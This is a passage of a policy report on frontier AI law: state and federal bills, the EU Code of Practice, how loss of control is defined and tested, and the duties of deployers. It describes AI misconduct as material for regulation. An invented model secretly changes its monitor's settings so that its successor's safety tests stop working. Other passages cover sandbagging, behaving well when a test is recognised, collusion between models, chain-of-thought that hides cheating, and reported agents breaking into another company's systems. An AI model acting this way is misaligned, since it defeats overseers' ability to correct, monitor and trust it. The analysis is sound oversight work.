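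OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as proof of a "meaningful consensus" on the core elements of frontier safety. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds the consensus imperfect, with disagreement on key definitions and scope. Even full agreement among legislators would show that the design is politically feasible without showing that it reduces risk.

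In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI (2026) argues that federal law must ensure that developers' practices "adequately address" the risks, and that independent reviewers should confirm that standards are effective as well as followed. Birch would pass a review of compliance alone, but it would fail one that also checked whether its plan was effective.

### A duty of care

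Some federal proposals would require more than a published plan. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill under which developers of the most advanced models would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, including two Senate aides. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

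Under a duty of care, Birch could not defend itself simply by pointing to its own framework. The government could argue that a company that saw four attempts to disable monitoring and changed nothing was not trying to prevent a catastrophe. But a duty to have the "goal" of preventing one would be weak if courts took the word literally, because Birch could reply that it had the goal and thought its safeguards were good enough. A duty to take reasonable care would be firmer, because courts would compare Birch with a careful developer, and Alder's published framework would be evidence of what careful developers do. Published frameworks would then have a legal effect on companies that promise little, which they don't have under SB 53.

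A duty of care, like any broad duty, is still hard to check in advance. The power to block a release matters because it lets officials act on a judgement about risk before an accident, although they would need enough expertise to defend that judgement in court.

### The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), as introduced, combines the Californian design with a substantive test. Large developers would have to publish a framework and comply with it, as in SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would have to review them every year.

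The Under Secretary could use these requirements to ban vague thresholds like Birch's. But Section 4, which contains the duty to have a framework and the penalty for breaking it, doesn't mention them. Trahan's summary of the bill says that frameworks must meet the minimum requirements, and Congress could avoid a dispute by adding this to Section 4.

For the very largest developers, a licensed outside organisation would assess whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In its simplest form the test is

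*G* > *P* × *L*

where *G* is the expected benefit, *P* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause.

Suppose a model brings $20 billion in expected benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected annual loss is $10 billion, so the model passes the benefit test. Now suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the probability of catastrophe, preventing $5 billion in expected losses. The negligence formula would require the safeguard, but the benefit test would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The benefit test also lets gains to the company and its customers offset a risk that falls mostly on other people.

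The bill contains no direct penalty for failing the test. A developer must report what it has done or intends to do about the assessor's recommendations. It could face a penalty for not responding, but a poor response could be penalized only if the Under Secretary's regulations made the corrective action mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only if the risk was imminent.

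The bill's rules on false statements by developers are narrower than those in California's SB 53 because they cover only particular documents. A developer may not knowingly mislead readers of a transparency report. A large developer faces a penalty for false information in its registration with the Under Secretary, and a very large developer faces one for material misrepresentations or omissions in the report it files after an outside assessment. SB 53's prohibition covers statements made anywhere, such as in an interview or an advertisement.

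### Thresholds set by law

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company shared with members of Congress, relies on published safety plans, regular outside reviews and a narrow power to halt models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). To halt a model, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

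On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined further measures, including mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If the legal limit were one attempt in 500 trials, Birch could not use its model, even if its own framework allowed it. Someone would have to set that limit on thin evidence, but Birch currently sets its own limit on the same evidence and has a commercial interest in the result.

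Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would not depend on a company's safety plan, but it would require a test for recognising a superintelligent system before anyone builds it.

### The federal bills up to December 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the first version of their bill as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered frontier models as well as matters such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that this ban would have overridden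 a California law on training-data summaries.

The three-year bar drew most of the criticism. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because of its effect on state laws. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed that part during seven weeks of consultation and introduced the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others.

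On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would protect stricter state laws and add disclosure and audit duties for the use of AI to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan might proceed without him.

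On the same day, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, announced a competing proposal called the SAFE AI Act, which has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. The sponsors released only an outline, and how strongly a safety duty binds developers depends on its exact wording.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version and puts Thune and Cruz in the Senate minority.

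### Ceiling, floor or neither

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which prevents states from adopting stricter rules, or a floor, which still allows them to. It can also leave state law in place except where the two directly conflict.

| Design | Stricter state law | Weaker state law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Gives way | Gives way | FRONTIER Act as introduced, for three subjects |
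| Floor | Stands | Gives way | Trahan's revision |
| No special rule | Stands unless it conflicts with federal law | Stands unless it conflicts with federal law | The position without a new federal statute |

Under the July bill, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's July summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, though a state could argue that existing obligations are not new. Unlike the June draft, the July bill sets no end date for this limit on state laws.

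Under the July bill's wording, New York could not require companies to publish a safety plan, yet it could perhaps revive the prohibition on releasing unreasonably dangerous models that it dropped from the RAISE Act. A law that only prohibited such releases would not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports.

The ceiling may also apply to more companies than the federal duties do. The clause refers to AI developers and AI models in general, while the duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, would have no federal duties, and a state might be unable to impose its own. A court could avoid this result because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, but that definition does not clearly limit the part on incident reporting.

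Industry groups defend a ceiling on grounds of cost. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel on 1 December that companies need one consistent national approach. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on the assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of little use for judging the cost of three similar laws on safety frameworks. If those laws agree as much as OpenAI believes, complying with all three should not cost much more than complying with one.

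The case against a ceiling is strongest while knowledge is changing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to a three-year bar at the same panel, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A federal ceiling also prevents states from making up for weaknesses in the federal law. If the Under Secretary accepted frameworks like Birch's, no state could demand a better one.

A floor avoids this, but somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this problem about Trahan's revision. The July bill gives developers 72 hours to report most critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, but California has the broader rule on misleading statements. A court comparing the two laws as wholes would have no obvious answer. Comparing them rule by rule is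 easier and would keep the stricter rule on each point, but companies would have to follow a mixture of both laws.

California already uses another way to reduce duplication. For incident reporting, the state may designate a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to or stricter than its own, and companies that follow the federal rule then count as complying with California's. The state must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. Extending this method to safety frameworks would spare companies duplicate work without requiring Congress to override state law, but each state would have to agree to it.

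## What do these duties require for loss of control?

A developer can't plan for loss of control, or break a promise about it, until someone has defined the term. European and American drafters have defined it differently. The EU's Code of Practice defines it by whether the people in charge can still steer and stop the model. California's law and the federal bills define it by what the model does, and cover only cases where the possible damage is very large.

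### The definitions, word by word

The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models never mention loss of control. The closest text is Recital 110, which lists risks that international bodies have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and separately mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Drawing on this recital, the Code makes loss of control one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. In Appendix 1, Samwald and colleagues define it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

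Each of the three verbs adds to the definition. For example, staff may be able to shut a model down but not modify it, if no amount of retraining stops it from misleading them. Because of the word "reliably", a model that obeys a stop command only 99 times in 100 arguably falls within the definition too. The appendix names possible causes, such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals, but it doesn't require any of them.

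SB 53 covers loss of control under "catastrophic risk" rather than defining it separately. Catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and a model committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Both count only if a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators in other states have borrowed the wording. Illinois's SB 3261 repeats the clause on evading control, and New York's A 9449 repeats the casualty and damage thresholds.

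The federal drafts use the same thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June version covered "harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight". The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House in July, lists evading control as a separate category. It also counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, without defining it or setting a minimum harm. California's equivalent applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. A 2025 federal bill was more direct. Biometric Update reported that its central defined term covered loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior".

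The differences show up in particular cases.

| Situation | Code of Practice | SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies its weights to an outside server, then does nothing | Covered, because nobody can reliably shut down the copy | Covered only if this creates a material risk of harm above the thresholds |
| A model trading unattended steals $2 billion in one transaction, but stops when told to | Doubtful, because people could still stop it | Covered as theft without meaningful oversight |
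| Retraining keeps failing to stop a model from misleading its testers | Covered, because nobody can reliably modify it | Arguably evasion, but the same thresholds apply |
| Hospitals depend on a model so heavily that switching it off would kill patients | Arguable | Probably not covered, because the model has evaded nobody |

The American wording is also difficult to apply because its test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it, and crimes such as theft and murder normally require a guilty state of mind. A court would have to decide what state of mind to imagine the human having.

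The Code's definition suits a duty to assess risk, because a company can notice that it is losing the ability to correct a model long before anyone gets hurt. The American definition suits a penalty better, because a prosecutor can prove a death toll more easily than a gradual loss of that ability.

### From the definition to a work plan

SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer, while the Code is more specific. Cyber tests delayed the release of Heron, the invented 400-billion-parameter model, and the Code requires its developer to go through the same process for loss of control.

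The developer begins by writing down how control could be lost. In one scenario, engineers let the developer's AI model, Heron, run overnight experiments for its successor. Heron has credentials for the computing cluster and can edit the code that scores the successor's safety tests. During training, Heron learned that unfinished jobs earn low scores, so when a monitoring program is about to interrupt a long job, Heron changes the program's settings. Nobody notices the change, and the successor passes safety tests that no longer work.

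For this to happen, Heron would need certain abilities, a tendency to put finishing the job above staying within its permissions, and an opportunity, which the credentials provide. The Code divides its list of risk sources in the same way, into capabilities, propensities and affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do).

| Source of risk | What testers look for, in general terms |
|---|---|
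| Autonomy and long-range planning | How long a task the model can finish without help |
| Self-replication | Whether it can set up a working copy of itself in a sealed environment |
| Automated AI research | How much of a researcher's work it can do |
| Evading oversight | Whether it can recognise a test or hide a side task from a monitor |
| Deception, power-seeking, resistance to correction | Whether it misreports its work, gathers access it doesn't need or works against changes to its goals |
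| Collusion | Whether a model that checks another model covers up for it |
| Affordances | Which tools, credentials and human checks it will have in practice |

For misuse risks, the Code requires testers to try as hard as a likely attacker would. Loss of control has no attacker, so the important benchmark is the Code's other one, which requires tests to match how people are expected to use the model. If Heron will work overnight with cluster credentials, testing it in a chat window isn't enough.

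The version of Heron with the fewest safeguards is the right one for measuring what Heron can do. But it may lack the safety training that partly shapes Heron's tendencies, so the testers also need the version that staff will use. The company can't report only on the version that behaves better, because under the Code "the model" means all the versions that together create the risk.

The company then needs safeguards. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, so the company's security plan must cover the possibility that Heron copies its own weights or sabotages training. The listed security measures include isolating the model from the rest of the network and checking training data for tampering. The Code also suggests a safety measure, protecting safeguards from the model itself. A Model Report must describe the limits of each safeguard.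 The Code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify.

The security rules leave a gap for loss of control because they exempt any model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would just download the better model. But a weaker model running inside a company with the company's passwords can do things that a downloaded model can't.

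After release, the company must give independent evaluators access to the model's written reasoning, where there is any.

Members of Congress have proposed narrower duties. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This covers shutdown, one of the three actions the Code lists. A shutdown method works only on the copies that a company controls, and only if somebody realises in time that it is needed. Other proposals came after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted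 rules on keeping models contained.

### A model that recognises the test

A model might behave differently when someone tests it. The Code's definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and testers must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of this.

A model could hide an ability, which testers call sandbagging, or it could hide a tendency by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Testers have a better chance of exposing a hidden ability, because they can train the model further on the task and see whether its score rises by more than the extra training should explain. They have no equally direct method for exposing a hidden tendency, but they can make the test resemble ordinary work, compare the model's behaviour in obvious and disguised tests, or look for signs of deception in its internal calculations. The Code supports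 this last method by giving evaluators access to those calculations where appropriate.

It also requires "external validity", meaning that test results should be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can show this by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions. For Heron, the company could record that the test network was smaller than the real one and contained no customer data. The company would still have to judge whether Heron could notice the difference.

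### What 122 test runs can show

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). Because the number of runs is small, the underlying rate in those tests could be considerably higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

Suppose instead that all 122 runs had been clean. This would not mean that the rate was zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no event in *n* runs is

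(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer for small *p* is

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 122 clean runs, it gives 3/122, or about 2.5%. A developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single unsanctioned action would raise the requirement to about 47,000 runs.

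Even one unsanctioned action per 10,000 tasks may be too many. A model that performs a million tasks a day would take about 100 such actions daily.

Checking the runs may be harder to arrange than carrying them out. If a run takes an hour, a thousand copies of the model can finish 30,000 runs in 30 hours. If a person then needs ten minutes to read the record of each run, reading them all takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. Companies will want to give this job to other models, which brings back the problem of collusion.

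The same arithmetic applies to a limit written into a safety framework. Alder, the invented company with the strict framework, allows no more than one attempt to disable monitoring in 500 trials. A model with a true rate of two in 500 would pass about 41% of the time. If Alder reran the trials after each small change to the model, it would probably get a pass before long without making the model any safer. A rule would need to set how many times a developer may run the test, as well as the limit.

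These figures all describe the rate in the test, and the rate in real use could differ. Testers often design situations to elicit misbehavior, which raises the test rate. An unsanctioned action may also be trivial, such as opening a file without permission, so 8% is not the probability of a disaster. But if the 122 runs used only a few different scenarios, they contain less information than 122 independent runs would, so the true interval is wider and its upper end is higher.

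The upper bound on a model's failure rate depends most on whether the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it acts when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, even an unlimited number of clean runs provides no such evidence.

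Even without deception, test results may not carry over to a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first attempt lost money, and Claude even proposed to deliver products in person. Performance in Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models and oversight tools. But when the same system moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An evaluator who had seen only the second trial at Anthropic would have been too optimistic about how the system would perform elsewhere. The stakes were small, but a safety test with the same weakness could mislead a company about a much more serious risk.

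### Where to set the limit

Every signatory of the Code must set an acceptance criterion for loss of control before it can decide whether to proceed. This is harder than setting one for cyber offence, where METR could rate a challenge by how many hours a human expert would need for it. A commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in June 2026, objects that loss of control has no agreed evaluation method. It notes that OpenAI would have a federal centre develop the methods later, together with the companies it would measure. The commentary makes the same complaint about cyber and weapons capabilities, so the difference is one of degree, but cyber testers can at least compare a model with human attackers.

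The Code requires risk tiers to be based on capabilities and allows tendencies only as an optional addition, so Alder's limit on attempts to disable monitoring wouldn't satisfy the Code by itself. A company could add a tier such as "can do a month of AI research without help". An obedient model and a disobedient one with equal abilities would then be in the same tier, even though the difference in obedience matters most.

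The safety margin is also hard to apply to loss of control. Heron's company could double a result of 25 hours, but if Heron makes no attempt to disable monitoring in 500 trials, doubling the result still gives zero. The company could instead use the upper bound from the rule of three, 0.6%, but this assumes that the trials resemble real use. The Code also requires the margin to allow for the possibility that safeguards will be bypassed. The company can hire testers to imitate the outsiders who would try this for cyber offence, but for loss of control the model itself may try, and the company might never have seen its best effort.

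The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act has the same difficulty. Suppose a loss of control would cost $1 trillion and experts put its annual probability somewhere between one in a million and one in a hundred. The expected annual loss is then between $1 million and $10 billion. A model with $1 billion in expected benefits would pass easily at the lowest estimate and fail by a factor of ten at the highest. Companies also can't narrow the range by trial and error if the first failure is irreversible.

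Exceeding a numerical limit on loss of control should trigger further action by the company, such as adding safeguards or calling in outside testers. But a result below the limit doesn't show that the model is safe.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text has been one of the best tools for detecting bad intentions, because a model that plans to disable a monitor may write this down. But there is evidence that the reasoning of newer models is harder to monitor. The text may be harder to follow or may leave out what determined the answer. Training can make this worse. If a company penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

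This weakens legal duties even though their wording stays the same. A developer that promised to monitor all of Heron's reasoning can keep that promise while learning less each year. The lost information also affects the statistics. If reviewers find 10 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs but catch only 60% of those that occur, the real number is about 17, or 14% of runs. At the same detection rate, 30,000 apparently clean runs would support an upper bound on the rate of only about 1 in 6,000.

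The Code addresses part of the problem by giving a less legible chain of thought as an example of a change that a developer should report to the AI Office. If a developer's justification for accepting a risk depends on monitoring, its Model Report should also list the loss of readable reasoning as a condition that would invalidate the justification. The developer would then have to update its assessment if that loss occurred. SB 53 and the framework duties in the July federal bill contain no comparable requirement.

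A better rule would require companies to measure how well their monitoring works. An outside tester could plant known cases of misbehaviour among thousands of ordinary records and count how many the monitor finds. An inspector could compare this number from one model to the next, and a steep drop would be a warning even if the monitor had reported no incidents. The number would probably be too high, because planted cases might be easier to spot than real ones.

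### Capability limits

Developers can avoid judging a model's intentions by limiting what it can do. A model that can't plan for more than an hour or operate a computer network is unlikely to escape control, whatever its tendencies. Capabilities are also easier to test than tendencies. Success at a task shows that the model can do it, although a failure may be sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose.

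These abilities are hard to limit because they are commercially valuable. Customers want agents that work for days without supervision, and developers want models that speed up their own research. A strict limit would therefore prohibit much of what the industry is trying to build, while a loose one would take effect only after the risk had become serious.

The ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed shows how hard it is to draft such a limit. WLRN quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. A court applying the first part would need to know which humans and which tasks the legislators meant, because computers have exceeded human performance at some tasks for decades. The second part describes the danger more closely, but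 nobody could safely test whether a system met it.

Capability limits are most useful as one stage in a longer process. A developer can rely on them while its model clearly lacks the relevant abilities, but needs a different argument once the model has them.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the company wants to let Heron run overnight experiments, it could argue that Heron cannot escape control, that the safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Capability tests would provide the evidence for the first argument. For the second, testers would attack the safeguards as a hostile model would. The third would require evidence about Heron's tendencies, which is currently the weakest kind.

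The Code doesn't use the term, but the justification in a Model Report is similar. It lets an official look for the weakest step in the argument and ask, for example, whether the argument still holds if Heron recognises the test environment.

The risk of an undetected escape depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose monitoring misses 5% of escape attempts and the sealed environment fails to stop 1%. If the failures are unrelated, only one attempt in 2,000 gets past both. But a model that waits until it finds a weakness in the environment may also have learned when it isn't being monitored. In the worst case, monitoring misses every attempt that gets out of the environment, and the figure rises to one in 100. A company that multiplied the two numbers without checking for a shared cause could therefore understate the risk by a factor of 20.

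The company that wants to proceed usually writes the safety case, which can be long, technical and persuasive while resting on a single untested assumption. An engineer's hunch is not evidence, and neither is a confident paragraph in a Model Report. The method works only if a competent outsider has the time and access to challenge the argument before the company acts on it.

### Conditions on training

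Assessing risks only at release is too late, and some risks need to be assessed before internal deployment. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Models can also act through real tools during training, so some of the risk begins before there is a finished model to assess.

The Code requires only lighter tests during training. For loss of control, a legislator could require a full assessment at two earlier points: before a model in training gets access to real tools or the internet, and before staff use it to build other models. Both points are easy to identify from a company's records.

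Part of the cost of a pause is idle hardware. If 10,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a two-week pause costs about $6.7 million, which is small for a company that can afford such a training run. Losing two weeks to a competitor may cost far more, which is a reason to put the condition in a law that applies to all developers.

### Would the law have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI made this decision under its own standard, and whether any law would have required it depends largely on what that standard said.

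OpenAI has signed the Code, so it must not release a model in the EU if it finds the risk unacceptable. Whether a model exceeds its permissions is plainly relevant to whether people can "reliably direct" it. But OpenAI sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and with different criteria it could have concluded that extra monitoring was enough. If it did find the risk unacceptable, the Code would also have required it to deal with the risk before continuing to use the model internally. This is stricter than shelving the release, although it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers a model that never reaches the market.

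California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, so a release would have broken the law if the framework ruled out releasing a model with these test results. SB 53 has no separate rule against releasing a model that oversteps its permissions. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its original version banned unreasonably dangerous releases, which would have been the most direct legal basis for stopping this one, but the final version does not include that ban.

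The FRONTIER Act would probably not have compelled the decision either. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. Test results showing that a model sometimes exceeds its scope fall far short of proving that more than 50 people are about to die. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools for closing gaps in risk mitigation before a catastrophe is imminent. With such tools, a regulator could have required new tests and a better safety case for GPT-6.1 Astra without having to prove an emergency.

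### Is the risk too speculative for a law?

President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. He said this after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and he asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Their call is weak evidence for or against the claim. They may be sincere, since they seem to be arguing against their own interest, but strict rules could also protect large companies from new competitors.

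More careful sceptics can grant that the risk may be real and still object to these duties. No AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, and testers have often set up the situations in which models misbehave. Companies that spend time on such scenarios have less time for documented harms such as discrimination, which was the Center for Democracy and Technology's complaint about the Code's first draft. A legal objection is that the key terms may be hard to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the commentary on OpenAI's proposals points out that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. Loss of control is much less familiar than hacking, so companies could face penalties under terms that nobody can apply consistently.

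Supporters of legislation can reply that the smaller events have already happened. Agents have taken unsanctioned actions in a government institute's tests and have broken into another company's systems. Neither event shows that a catastrophe is likely, but the same behaviour would be dangerous in a more capable model with more access. Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data. That principle is weak on its own because it could justify almost any restriction. It is stronger here because the harm might be irreversible and legislators can start with duties that produce the missing data.

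The sceptics' objections are therefore stronger against some duties than others. If the risk turns out to be small, a duty to run tests, record the results and show them to an official will have cost a few very large companies a modest amount of money, and the records will help to prove the sceptics right. A permanent ban or a strict numerical limit would cost much more in that case, and the available tests are too weak to show where to set the limit. A power to delay a particular model falls between the two, and is easier to defend when the evidence comes from tests of that model.

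## What can the law ask of deployers and users?

A model that works around its controls can do little harm until somebody gives it passwords, a bank account or a connection to machinery. Outside the developer's own company, customers usually give it this access. Legislators therefore have to decide how much of the work of controlling AI to assign to the companies that use it, and how much to private individuals.

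### Control, foreseeability and benefit

Lawyers commonly place a duty to prevent harm on the party that controls its cause, could have foreseen it, or profits from the activity. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, finds these three principles and a fourth, capability, in the AI Act. The developer controls the training data and the built-in safeguards, so it should answer for flaws in them. The deployer controls who uses the system, for which tasks, and whether a person checks the results.

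The EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate images requires providers to build in reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to generate such images, according to recital 12 in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A company that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator to design furniture therefore does not break the ban, even if the generator accidentally produces a forbidden image.

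The principles of control and foreseeability can also conflict. Teichmann attributes the Act's lighter rules for open models to the developer's reduced control over published weights. But the developer could have foreseen that somebody would remove the safeguards. The Act does not relax its rules for open models with systemic risk, where foreseeability outweighs control.

Benefit is harder to apply, because the answer depends on whether one looks at a single contract or at all of the developer's contracts together. Suppose an accounting agent saves the company deploying it €200,000 a year, of which €5,000 goes to the developer of the underlying model. The deployer gets nearly all the benefit from this contract. But if 10,000 companies sign similar contracts, the developer receives €50 million a year and gains far more than any single customer.

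Often the developer and whoever customises the model both contribute to the harm. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe the model's output as a joint product of both parties. They want the developer to test the original model in general conditions and the customiser to test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If something goes wrong, investigators can give the original model the same request. If the original behaves properly, Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to blame the customisation.

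Testing the original model is a good way to trace a false statement to a customer's documents, but it works poorly for investigating an agent. If an agent misuses a payment system, the original model will pass the test because it has no access to one, even if the agent's tendency to get around obstacles came from training.

When either the developer or its customers could reduce a risk, the law can sometimes assign the duty to whoever can do it at lower cost. Suppose the developer could remove a dangerous behaviour for €2 million, while 10,000 customers would each have to spend €1,000 on a filter. The filters would cost €10 million in total and might not work equally well. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly prefer changing the model when every company building on it would otherwise need the same safeguard. They also note that software makers in the United States shifted risk onto end users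 who had little practical control over it. A legislator who leaves the division of duties to contracts should expect the same result, because a small customer cannot negotiate with a large developer.

### What the developer must tell companies that build on its model

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires a model's developer to give companies that build products on the model enough information to gain "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

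The list does not include the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. For Heron, the invented 400-billion-parameter model, these results go to the AI Office in the Model Report. A software firm could argue that it can't understand Heron's limitations without knowing how often the model tried to disable its monitoring. The developer could reply that Annex XII doesn't mention such tests and that Article 53 protects its trade secrets. The software firm has the better argument if the behaviour would affect its product, but it would have to suspect that the results exist before it could ask for them.

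Article 53(1)(b) also benefits only companies that build AI systems. A deployer that buys a finished tool depends on the information the vendor passes on. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some risks arise only once a model is running with particular tools in a particular company, so even a candid developer cannot describe every risk.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

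The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives an example of a change of purpose. If a recruiter uses Microsoft's Copilot to translate and summarise CVs but judges the candidates herself, her employer remains a deployer. If her team uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a risk-management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. This can happen even if the team hasn't trained a model, so the one-third compute rule for modified models is irrelevant here.

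The original provider then no longer has that role. The European Union kept this transfer in the Digital Omnibus but set out how the original provider must cooperate. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It has none of these duties if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

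Vendors have a strong reason to use this exception. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the other materials suggest such uses. A vendor that excludes these uses consistently avoids the high-risk rules and probably the duty to cooperate. An employer that still builds a recruitment agent on the system would have all the duties of a provider and no right to the vendor's help. This may discourage reckless adaptation, but an employer that goes ahead will know less about the system than the law assumes.

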